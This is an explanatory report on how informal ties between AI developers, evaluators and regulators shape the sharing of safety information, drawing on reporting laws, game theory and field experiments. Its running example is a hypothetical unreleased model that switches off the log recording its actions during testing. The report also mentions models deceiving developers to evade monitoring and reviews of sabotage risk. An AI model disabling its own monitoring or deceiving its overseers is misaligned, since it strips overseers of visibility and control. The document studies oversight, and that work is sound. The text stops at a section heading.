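# Informal relationships between AI developers, evaluators and regulators, and their effect on information sharing

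## Who holds which information, and what an informal relationship is

Laws and contracts require AI companies, the organisations that test their models and the public bodies that oversee them to share some information with one another. Other information passes between them because people in these organisations know one another and choose to talk. For example, a researcher might mention a strange result to a former colleague who now works for a government, or a company's safety lead might answer a tester's question when no agreement obliges her to. These informal contacts may bring information out sooner, more fully and more candidly than a rule would, but they may also keep it within a small circle of people who get on well and would rather not embarrass each other.

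### Developers, evaluators and regulators

A developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Some evaluators are private, such as METR, an independent research organisation. Others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information or impose penalties, such as the European Union's AI Office.

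Officials from government evaluators and regulators talk to the same people at the same companies, but AISI, an evaluator, has no power to compel a developer to show it anything. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models wrote that AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce", while praising its recruitment in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. AISI's head-hunters had travelled to California, offered far more than the usual government pay, and hired technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This movement of staff between overseers and the organisations they oversee, known as the revolving door, is one of the most obvious ways for an informal relationship to begin, because the recruit already knows whom to contact.

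### What developers know and outsiders do not

The relevant information includes test results, access to models, security incidents, the internal use of unreleased models, and testing methods. Developers start out with most of it. Their staff test a model repeatedly during training, control who may use it, keep the logs that would show a break-in or a misbehaving model, and know what work they give to unreleased models.

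Testing methods are a partial exception. An evaluator designs its own tests and may have good reason to keep the details from a developer, whose staff could otherwise train a model to pass them, even unintentionally. Evaluators also hold the results of the tests they run, which a developer may badly want. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic and OpenAI, which let AISI and CAISI work on non-public versions of their safeguards and then used the weaknesses these government testers found to strengthen the safeguards.

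Outsiders know least about how developers use models internally. Anyone with an account can probe a released model and publish what they find, but outsiders can't probe a model that only the company's staff can access. Developers increasingly give their most capable models serious internal work, such as writing research code, generating training data and evaluating other models. Charnock and colleagues listed what an outsider would need to know about this work. Their list includes several things a customer could not learn by using the public product: how much of the company's internal computing goes to such models, whether they typically run for seconds or days without a human steering them, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has checked if the model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it.

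A developer can write the answers down in a report, but the reader has little to check the report against. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outside party can check. They still think the incentive to mislead is weak, because California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which regulators can compare with later findings. This argument is fair for claims that somebody eventually gets to test, but it is less reassuring for internal use, because the developer holds the findings that would contradict what it published.

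Much of the most important information is adverse, meaning that its release could harm the party that holds it. Examples include a failed safety test and a break-in. One danger is that the developer withholds such information. Another, which Charnock and colleagues take from METR, is that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely, so that there is no unfavourable finding to share.

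### What developers must report

Informal relationships can only add to the information that developers must already share under formal duties. The European Union's *AI Act* requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers may sign as a way of complying with the Act, specifies the number of days. California's duties come from the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), and New York's come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*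 (2026).

| | EU (signatories of the code) | California | New York (from January 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
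| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Regular reports to government | Unredacted report on each model by the time it goes on the market | Summary of risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months | Summary of risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months |
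| Later account of incidents | Final report to the same authorities within 60 days of resolution | Yearly anonymised report to the legislature and governor, from 2027 | Yearly anonymised report to the governor and legislative leaders, from 2028 |

The reporting deadlines start only when an event meets a definition, and California and New York use the same one. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters of the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Signatories of the EU code, by contrast, have five days to report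 a serious breach in which someone takes model weights, even if nobody is hurt.

Little of what developers report to government goes any further. The California Legislature exempted both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services "may" send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor would receive the incident reports, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, but the statute does not require officials to send them. New York's office will have similar discretion, and a report that it passes to another government body stays exempt from disclosure there.

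The formal rules also leave some room for personal judgement. A signatory of the EU code may deliver its model report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Officials will presumably judge good faith partly on how the company has dealt with them before. In New York, each large developer must name three contacts for the state, the first of whom answers the state's inquiries. After a year of inquiries, the people involved will know each other.

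Evaluators mostly depend on agreements rather than statutes for access. SB 53 does not directly require developers to let third parties test their models, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and publish the extent of their involvement in each new model, but that involvement could be small. Written terms can settle which version of a model an evaluator's staff may test, which documents they may read and what they may publish, but the developer chooses whether to sign. The evaluator therefore has voluntary access, meaning access to models or documents that the developer grants and may withdraw. Even under written terms, a good deal depends on conversation, because no contract can specify in advance how frankly a developer's staff will answer follow-up questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its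 models, Anthropic shared existing internal documents and its staff answered METR's questions, some of which METR asked orally.

### Informal briefings and incident reports

Most of what an engineer might want to tell a government falls under none of these duties. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, helps show where the boundary lies. The Forum is an industry body that runs an agreement for sharing safety information among its members, which are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

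The Forum defines an incident report as a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Reports go only from company to government, usually because a law requires them. Information sharing is continuous, runs in both directions and typically happens before anything has gone wrong. The Forum gives the example of a developer briefing an agency on a new capability, an emerging threat or early findings from its internal red-teaming (attempts by its own testers to make a model misbehave). Such an exchange may be "informal, ongoing, and shaped by mutual agreement". The Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses and lesser anomalies better than mandatory reporting does, because a duty to report every one would obscure the serious cases and discourage people from volunteering early warnings.

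It also warns governments against making participation in voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report. It argues that companies that fear a penalty will hold back, and the sharing will lose its value. This is plausible, but it is also what one would expect an association of developers to argue, and the brief contains no case of a developer that stayed silent for this reason. A regulator could reasonably have the opposite worry, that a company will give a friendly briefing and then treat the matter as closed even though a notification was due.

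The two are harder to separate in practice than on paper. New York's 72-hour reporting period can begin when a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an employee briefs an official on Monday and the company files its report the following Monday, the briefing could be evidence that the report was late. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that employees should not give such briefings.

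### A phone call before any report is due

An informal relationship is repeated personal contact between people in different organisations that goes beyond what a law or contract requires. Suppose an engineer is testing an unreleased model and finds that in a few runs it switched off the log that records its actions. She doesn't know why, and it could be a fault in the test. Nobody has come to harm, and the test was meant to provoke this sort of behaviour, so it wouldn't count as an incident under California or New York law. The next quarterly summary is ten weeks away and may not mention it. She phones an official she knows from an earlier round of testing and tells him what she saw.

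The call depends on trust, which is the willingness to rely on another party's conduct without being able to check or compel it. The engineer cannot check whether the official will repeat the story to a journalist or to a colleague in enforcement, and the official cannot check whether she has told him about every run. Social capital is the trust, norms and contacts across a wider network that let its members cooperate more easily. It includes the engineer's knowledge of which official to ring among several hundred, a shared understanding that a tentative finding is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the chance for a new colleague of hers to ring the same official next year and mention her name.

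If the official worked at AISI, he could offer technical help but could not punish the company. At a regulator, he would have a formal backstop, meaning a legal power or binding duty that applies if voluntary sharing fails. That backstop might make the engineer more guarded, or it might be why her employer lets her call at all.

### How to judge such a relationship

Whether the call helped depends on how much information the developer shared, how soon, how candidly, and who else can see it. Judging each of these requires comparing it with what would have happened if the engineer and the official had never met.

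Speed, the number of days between a discovery and an outsider hearing of it, is the easiest to measure. Here it is hours in one case and ten weeks or never in the other. Amount is much harder, because the proper measure is the share of what the developer knows that it passes on, and no outsider can see the total. A company that reports twelve problems may be more open than one that reports three, or it may just have more problems. Candour is different from amount, because a forty-page report can be complete and still present every result in its most flattering form, whereas the engineer on the phone says that she is worried, that she can't explain the result, and that a colleague thinks she is overreacting. One sign of candour is that the developer shares adverse information, especially before it has a fix to announce.

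Private sharing is passing information to the other party in the relationship, and onward disclosure is passing that information on to the public, a legislature or another authority. An informal relationship may increase the first while reducing the second. The engineer shares a great deal with the official in her call, but the call may leave no record beyond his memory. A reportable incident would at least have gone into a file and from there, anonymised, into a yearly report to legislators. The engineer is willing to call the official because he is discreet, and she may not call again if the story gets out, so he also has a reason to keep the result from everyone else.

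A private evaluator has more at stake because it needs the developer's permission to do its next piece of work. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's law doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making a report or taking part in a government investigation. An evaluator that tells the authorities something the developer wanted kept private could lose its access and have no remedy under that law.

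An overseer is usually called captured when it comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of those it oversees. Silence alone does not prove capture. Details of an unrepaired weakness are useful to attackers, and Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a promise of confidentiality makes developers less averse to scrutiny and reviews more open. So an overseer may have to pass on little of what it hears in order to hear anything at all. Whether that is worthwhile depends a good deal on what the person who hears can do. A regulator that learns of the switched-off log can demand the test records without telling the public. An official at AISI can only ask the company for them and, if it refuses, take the matter to somebody else.

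## What theory predicts when the parties' interests conflict

The engineer who phoned the official about the switched-off log wanted him to know what she had seen. But her employer might have preferred her to keep quiet, because news of a model that disables its own monitoring could delay a release or alarm investors. Economists and sociologists have studied such conflicts for decades, mostly with factories and salesmen in mind. Their models help show when a developer would tell an official something it would rather hide, when the official should believe the developer, and when he would pass the information on.

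### Repeated dealings

Suppose that a developer discovers an incident that no law obliges it to report. Hiding the incident saves the developer k, which covers the delay, embarrassment and staff time that a report would cost. The official finds out anyway with probability p. If he does, he stops treating the developer cooperatively, and it loses quick answers, early test results and the benefit of the doubt, which together are worth v in each later period. The developer values a benefit one period away at δ times what it would be worth today, where δ is a little below 1. All future cooperation is therefore worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1−δ). A developer that hides the incident loses this sum with probability p, so it reports if

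k ≤ pδv/(1−δ).

If, for illustration, v = 1, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, future cooperation is worth 19, and the developer will accept a loss of up to half of that, 9.5, to avoid risking it. It will therefore report news if doing so means a loss of 5, but hide it if the loss would be 15. So even a valuable relationship may not be enough to make the developer report its worst news.

Now suppose that the cooperation depends on one official, who stays in his job each period with probability 0.9, and that his successor starts afresh. δ falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The bound, and with it the incentive to report, falls by more than two thirds to about 2.9, so the developer hides the item costing 5 as well.

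This calculation assumes that the official never holds an honest report against the developer. If an honest report had a 0.3 probability of ending the cooperation, the bound in the original example would be (0.5 − 0.3) × 19 = 3.8, and the developer would again hide both items. An official who wants to hear about incidents therefore has to react fairly calmly when developers report them.

John Scholz applied similar reasoning to pollution control in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). In his example, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) reproduce in *Responsive Regulation*, a firm either makes a real effort to cut its sulphur emissions or evades the rules. The agency either overlooks technical violations or enforces every rule.

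| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm makes a real effort | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

In any single year, the firm saves money by evading and the agency removes more sulphur by being strict, whatever the other does. But both do worse when the firm evades and the agency is strict than when the firm complies and the agency is flexible. Scholz proposes tit for tat: the agency stays flexible until the firm evades, then turns strict, and relents once the firm complies again. On his figures, a firm that cheats saves $1 million this year and pays an extra $1 million in every later year that the conflict lasts, so cheating pays only if the firm values next year's dollar at less than 50 cents. This is the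 reporting condition with k, v and p all equal to 1.

That last value makes Scholz's example easier than the engineer's. The agency in Scholz's example can tell that the firm has cheated, whereas the official in the engineer's can't respond to a hidden incident until somebody tells him about it.

### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what a developer might tell an official on the phone is opinion, such as "we think this was a fault in the test". Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from such talk.

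Imagine that a test result lies somewhere between 0 (alarming) and 1 (harmless), with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows it. The official wants to respond to the result as it is, and the developer wants him to respond as if it were better by an amount b, the bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants. The developer can't simply state the number, because if the official believed it, the developer would add b to the truth, and he would learn to discount whatever it told him. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the developer in effect reveals only which of several ranges the result falls in. Coarse statements survive because moving up from one range to the next would be a bigger exaggeration than the developer wants. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof in a *Corrigendum*, but the theorem stands.)

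A developer whose result lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between claiming one and claiming the other. This indifference makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N−1)b, which must be less than 1 for all the ranges to fit. The most informative equilibrium therefore has the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

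| Bias b | Messages the official can tell apart | Range that each covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1, so he learns nothing |

At a bias of 0.1, the developer can credibly call a result "worrying" if it is below 0.3 or "fine" if it is above. Worrying results average 0.15 and fine ones 0.65. A developer with a result of exactly 0.3 would like the official to act as if it were 0.4. Because 0.4 is halfway between the two averages, that developer has no preference between the two reports. "Fine" covers more than twice as wide a range of results as "worrying", so the official learns less from it.

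Crawford and Sobel also showed that talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. An informal relationship could bring those preferences closer if the developer's staff came to care more about what worries the official, or if the official came to see things as the developer does, which is capture. Either change would give the developer less reason to distort what it tells the official.

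A captured official can therefore sometimes respond more accurately than an independent one. If he wants exactly what the developer wants, the developer tells him the precise result, and his response is always too relaxed by b. When b is 0.1, his average squared error is 0.01, while an independent official, who is told only "worrying" or "fine", has an average squared error of about 0.031. But when b is 0.4, the captured official's error is 0.16 and the independent official's is only 0.083, even though the independent official learns nothing. Interests probably diverge by a lot when the news is a serious incident. The calculation covers only the official's own response, so it leaves out any harm from his keeping the result from everyone else.

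### Facts that somebody can check

Logs and test records differ from opinions because the official can inspect them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* says that most theory assumes either that people can lie without penalty or that they can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The results under the second assumption are far more optimistic about information sharing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. He may conceal any of them or be vague, but he may not say anything false. Milgrom noted that the game could also involve a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. If communication is free and the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same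 argument.

Suppose that every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, evenly spread, and that an official at first assumes a silent developer has a score of 50. Developers with more than 50 will show their scores. The developers who are still silent now average 25, so those with more than 25 will show theirs too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing it. The official can learn the scores without a friendly relationship, as long as he assumes the worst of any developer that stays silent.

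Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In the equilibrium he found, the salesman shows his most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. A developer that has run 200 tests and gets an hour of an official's time would likewise show its most favourable results. Regular meetings could help just by giving the official time to see more of them.

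Full disclosure depends heavily on the official knowing that there is something to disclose. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model could in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he left open what would happen if the buyer could not. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) addresses why managers withhold information. If investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news, he can publish good news and withhold bad news, because managers who know nothing are also silent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about tests that are occasionally inconclusive, which lets a seller conceal a poor result.

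Suppose that half of developers have run a particular test, that scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, and that the untested models would have scored the same on average. A developer that has run the test will then stay silent if its score is below about 41, the average score that the official attributes to silent developers. This cutoff falls to about 24 if 90 percent of developers have run the test, because silence is then more suspicious, and to zero if all of them have.

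This suggests that informal contact can be useful even if nobody reveals a result. If a researcher mentions over lunch that her team ran the sabotage test last month, the official doesn't learn the score, but her employer can no longer pretend that it has none. News from a competitor can have a similar effect. In *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, Dye and Sridharan (1995) note that after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, other banks made similar announcements. But a developer that expects outsiders to hear about every test has more reason to avoid tests it might fail. METR feared that pressure to publish would have this effect.

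### Persuasion backed by escalating sanctions

This section has so far treated the developer as a single calculating actor. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this was a poor description of companies, partly because of Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, pharmaceutical companies and nursing homes. Some managers cared about money and others about patients or workers, but most cared about both at different times. Nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone.

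Companies were also divided internally. Safety directors at mines and directors of nursing took inspectors aside, told them about dangers that head office had refused to pay to fix, and showed them the files that proved it. In the United States and Australia, inspectors rarely left a nursing home without at least one useful tip from its staff. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers got little information, while friendly persuaders got information they could later use to be tough. In the reporting model, tips like these raise p. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the bound rises from 9.5 to 15.2, and the developer reports even the news that costs 15.

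Ayres and Braithwaite didn't think friendliness alone would work. Staff talk to inspectors partly because they fear punishment and expect leniency if they cooperate, and they wouldn't have that reason if the agency never punished anyone. But a regulator that starts with punishment insults people who meant to comply, and companies respond by looking for loopholes. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped run US price controls during the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey if the threat to the 5 percent was credible. These figures are one administrator's impressions, but they show why a regulator might want to be able to both persuade and punish.

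Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed an enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins with persuasion. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. It moves back down when the company cooperates. The intermediate steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is to close a company down can hardly ever use it, and the company knows this. AISI can use persuasion but has no legal sanctions of its own, so it can escalate only if a regulator is prepared to impose them.

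The reporting model shows roughly how a penalty and a relationship can substitute for each other. If the developer also pays a fine F when the official discovers a hidden incident, the condition becomes k ≤ p[δv/(1−δ) + F]. With the original numbers, a fine of 11 is just enough to get the developer to share the news that costs it 15. If the contact person has a 0.1 probability of leaving each period, the fine has to be about 24. A regulator with good long-term relationships can therefore use milder penalties. This calculation ignores the resentment that Ayres and Braithwaite worried about, which might cause the engineer to stop calling.

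Ayres and Braithwaite had weak evidence for the pyramid. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite had studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found that some had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but almost never used them or prosecuted anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested that strong powers let these agencies rely on persuasion. They acknowledged that the data couldn't show whether the agencies achieved their goals. An agency might leave its powers unused because companies fear them or because it doesn't want to upset the companies, and it is hard to tell from outside which is the reason.

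### Capture and the third party

The same Australian study found that agencies were more likely to avoid prosecuting companies if they oversaw few of them, dealt with a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors to the same companies, and recruited many inspectors from the industry. Oversight of advanced AI is much like this, since there are only a few leading developers and AISI has hired technical staff from several of them. Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that these findings fit two explanations. Repeated contact makes cooperation worthwhile, and also gives a company time to find out whether an official will do it favours.

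Rotating staff is the usual defence against capture, but it shortens relationships. The fall in the reporting bound from 9.5 to 2.9 indicates how much information might be lost as a result.

Ayres and Braithwaite did not think all capture was harmful. They modelled a captured official as one who gives some weight to the firm's interests alongside the public's. Suppose each side gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An official who cares only about his own side's score has a reason to exploit a cooperative firm, because he gets 5 instead of 4. If the weights on the two scores sum to 1, he no longer wants to do this once the firm's weight exceeds 0.2. This makes him fairer and makes it safer for the firm to be open with him. Above 0.4, however, he would rather put up with a firm that cheats than retaliate. On these invented numbers,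 an official should give the firm's score a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, but he may find it hard to tell when he has passed the upper limit.

A lenient official can also hear less. If he overlooks half of the hidden incidents he discovers, the bound in the reporting model drops from 9.5 to 4.75, and the developer hides the item costing 5. The cheap-talk model seemed to imply the opposite, that developers are franker with an official who shares their outlook. Both could be true, because the developer has less reason to mislead such an official when he asks questions, but also less reason to volunteer information.

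An official who learns something from a developer may not pass it on. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled regulation as a chain in which a legislature relies on an agency for information about a firm. A firm that profits from the legislature's ignorance will try to get the agency to keep quiet. Laffont and Tirole found that interest groups have more power when they want inefficient regulation than when they want efficient regulation, where inefficiency means a large information gap between the firm and the legislature. This makes onward disclosure vulnerable, because an official can easily withhold a result when a developer wants him to.

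One proposed remedy is to reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation. For example, a developer would have less reason to seek an official's silence if legislators responded moderately to reported near misses instead of treating each one as a scandal.

Firms can influence officials without bribing them. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that firms can promise lenient officials well-paid jobs later. Ayres and Braithwaite count the time a company spends making friends with officials as another way to gain influence. An official may not notice being influenced this way.

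Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which adds a third party to the regulatory process to prevent harmful capture. A public interest group, such as a trade union in the case of workplace safety, would see all the information the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. The company would have to win over the group as well as the regulator, and if it succeeded, a rival group could expose the deal and take the first group's place. In a companion paper, also called *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), Laffont and Tirole considered a milder version, in which watchdog groups use a public hearing to challenge a regulator who may have sided with the industry.

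One worry is that the group will want to fight even cooperative companies. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that groups are often aggressive because officials exclude them. A group that can't tell whether a company is cheating will sometimes punish an honest one and spare a dishonest one, and both errors weaken a company's incentive to be honest. So they thought more information would make the group more reasonable, though they conceded that their case was purely theoretical. A critic objected in *Self-interest and responsive regulation* that they underestimated the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubted that their proposals would serve the general welfare.

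Tripartism guarantees that the group learns whatever the official learns, but the official may learn less. A developer that knows its report will reach a group with the power to sue faces a higher k. If k for the milder item rises from 5 to 12, the developer hides it, even from an official it has dealt with for years. For voluntary reports, this objection seems more serious than the one about aggressive groups, because good behaviour by the group cannot remove it entirely.

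### Closed networks and brokers

Sociologists have also studied the networks around pairs of people. In a closed network, the people who know one person also know each other. James Coleman's *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988) gives the example of New York diamond merchants, who hand each other bags of valuable stones to examine in private, without insurance. A merchant who stole one would lose his standing with his family, religious community and trade all at once.

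Closure strengthens the incentive to report. If three officials talk to each other, and all withdraw cooperation when one catches a developer hiding something, the bound triples from 9.5 to 28.5. The network can also survive an official's departure, because the remaining colleagues can tell a new official who has been honest. But its members can also withdraw cooperation from anyone who talks to outsiders. For example, if an official gives a developer's bad result to a legislator, the other developers may stop returning his calls.

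Ronald Burt studied brokers, people who connect groups that otherwise have little contact. A broker hears things early and hears different things from each group. A private evaluator that works with several competing developers and also talks to AISI is roughly such a broker. It may notice that two developers have the same problem when neither knows the other has it. But a broker is valuable partly because the groups don't talk directly, so it has some reason to keep them apart. Every group also has to trust it not to repeat too much.

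Trust can also make abuse easier, as Mark Granovetter argued in *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985). People in personal relationships usually behave better towards each other, but they also check on each other less, which gives a dishonest friend a better opportunity. An official who has worked happily with a developer for years may stop asking for the underlying logs. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as a result, the bound falls to 3.8, and the developer hides the item costing 5. Probably the most important question that theory leaves open is whether a relationship raises p, because staff give tips, or lowers it, because the official checks less.

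### Predictions that evidence can test

Reiss (2012) argued that scholars should stop the name-calling over capture and find out empirically when close relationships between industry and regulators serve the public. Researchers can use the models to help decide what to look for.

If a relationship works through one person, voluntary reports should fall when that person is about to leave. The fall should be largest for moderately damaging news, because a developer would report trivial matters and hide the worst either way. If the relationship works through a network, reports should not fall as long as the successor knows the people in it. Similar questions arise in models of information exchange between national supervisors.

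More contact should produce more reports, but most of the additional ones should concern milder problems. A rising number of reports is therefore weak evidence of openness. Better evidence would be whether the developer had already told its contacts about incidents that later became public through a leak or an independent test.

Theory predicts that friendliness has more effect on whether developers share opinions and tentative findings with an official than on whether they share records the official can inspect. For records, the official's knowledge that they exist should matter more than friendliness. This implies that developers will disclose a larger share of their bad results from tests that outsiders know they ran than from tests that outsiders don't know about.

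Theory predicts that developers will share more information voluntarily when officials can escalate penalties in small steps than when officials have no penalty, or only one too drastic to use. Laboratory experiments can directly vary the penalties and the number of times participants meet, but they usually involve students and small sums of money.

Rotating inspectors is perhaps the sharpest test of how long relationships affect information sharing. If they bring out information, a new inspector should learn less than the one he replaces. If they lead to capture, the old inspector may know about many problems but record few of them. A low number of recorded violations under a long-serving inspector could therefore mean that the company behaves well or that the inspector is lenient. One way to tell is to check which problems his replacement records in the first few visits, and how many of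 them had existed for years.

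## Controlled experiments on meetings, repetition and who pays the auditor

Ordinary records rarely show whether relationships cause openness. A developer with little to hide may both get on well with officials and report more, and officials may prefer to spend time with companies that already talk to them. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who meets whom, how often they meet, and who pays the auditor. If people then behave differently under different arrangements, the arrangements are very probably the reason.

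Controlled experiments are limited to people who agree to take part. The participants in the experiments below were owners of small Chinese firms, laboratory volunteers and pollution auditors in India. None involved an AI developer, and only the auditors handled news that could seriously hurt a company. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its likely size in AI.

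### Monthly meetings between managers

Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, tested what happens when company managers who don't know each other start to meet regularly. Working with a government department in Nanchang, in south-eastern China, they invited firms founded in the previous three years to join business associations. About 5,400 firms expressed interest. Cai and Szeidl picked 2,820 at random, put the managers of 1,500 into groups of about ten, and told the other 1,320 there was no room.

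The department chose a leader for each group, who arranged monthly meetings for a year. Members usually took turns hosting. Visitors toured the host's firm, then spent hours discussing loans, suppliers, hiring and government policy. Average attendance was 87 percent, partly because managers who came to at least 10 of the 12 meetings received a government certificate.

By the end of the year, the meetings had raised revenue by 8.1 percent compared with the control group. A year after the meetings stopped, the effect was 10.3 percent. Managers might have exaggerated their sales to please the researchers, so interviewers asked each firm's accountant, without warning, to show them the figure in the books. The meetings had no effect on the gap between reported sales and book sales.

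In the year after the programme ended, 57 percent of the managers still met someone from their group about once a month. They hadn't organised anything similar before the programme, even though the extra profit was roughly twice the cost of the meetings. Cai and Szeidl suggest this is because unfamiliar people are hard to find and trust, the work of organising falls on one person, and managers may have underestimated the benefits. An outside body may therefore have to arrange the first few meetings, even when everyone would gain from them.

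Cai and Szeidl ran a second experiment inside the first to measure directly whether managers passed information on. Higher revenue doesn't show that anyone was candid, because a manager could have found a new customer at a meeting without hearing anything the others would rather have kept to themselves.

### What managers told their competitors

In February 2014, about halfway through the year of meetings, the researchers phoned and texted randomly chosen managers about two little-known financial products. One was a government grant of up to 200,000 yuan (about $32,000) for the firm. The other was a savings product for the manager's own money, which paid almost 7 percent a year when similar products paid 4 or 5 percent. For each product, the researchers told nobody in about a third of the groups, half the managers in another third, and 80 percent of the managers in the rest. They later asked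 all the managers whether they had applied.

| Increase in the probability of applying, in percentage points | Grant for the firm | Savings product for the manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers told the manager directly (firms without meetings) | 37 | 54 |
| Researchers told someone else in the manager's group | 29 | 35 |
| The same, in groups with fewer competitors | 41 | 34 |
| The same, in groups with more competitors | 20 | 36 |

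Word of mouth was surprisingly effective. For the grant, having an informed person in the group had about four fifths the effect of a call from the researchers. Telling 80 percent of a group had little more effect than telling half, so apparently not many people had to be told for the news to spread. Word of mouth probably also reached more managers than these figures suggest, because some will have heard about a product and decided not to apply.

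Cai and Szeidl asked managers which members of their group they competed with, and split the groups at the median level of competition. News of the grant had about half as much effect in the more competitive groups. The gap was 21 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For the savings product, the gap was less than 2 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

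Managers seem to have held back only information that could help a rival's business. If competitors had simply disliked each other or talked less, news of the savings product should have spread less too. Cai and Szeidl also cite an independent experiment in Ghana by Hardy and McCasland, which varied competition and found that a new weaving technique spread less where competition was stronger.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum compete with each other, so on this evidence they would probably share a warning about an outside attacker more readily than a safety technique that also made their models more useful to customers. A developer has less reason to withhold such a technique from an official, who isn't a competitor, unless it thinks the official will pass it on to rivals.

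However, telling others about either product did not reveal adverse information. A manager who mentioned the grant might lose a small advantage, but was not admitting to a mistake. The experiment therefore covers only items for which k, the cost of sharing in the reporting model, is small. Even so, sharing was half as common when it could help a competitor get a grant as when k was almost zero.

The experiment also compared in-person meetings with no meetings, so it cannot show whether a half-day visit works better than a phone call. It does offer some evidence on how often people need to meet. Cai and Szeidl invited 466 of the managers to one additional meeting with about nine people from other groups. They later asked each manager to imagine having 100,000 yuan and giving some of it to a member of either the regular group or the one-off group. The amount given would triple, and the recipient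 could keep all of it. Managers offered nearly four times as much to the person they had met every month. They also did business with about 1.2 more members of their regular group than of the one-off group.

The money was imaginary, so the managers risked nothing by sounding trusting. The business partnerships were real, though, and they point the same way.

### Repeated conversations in the laboratory

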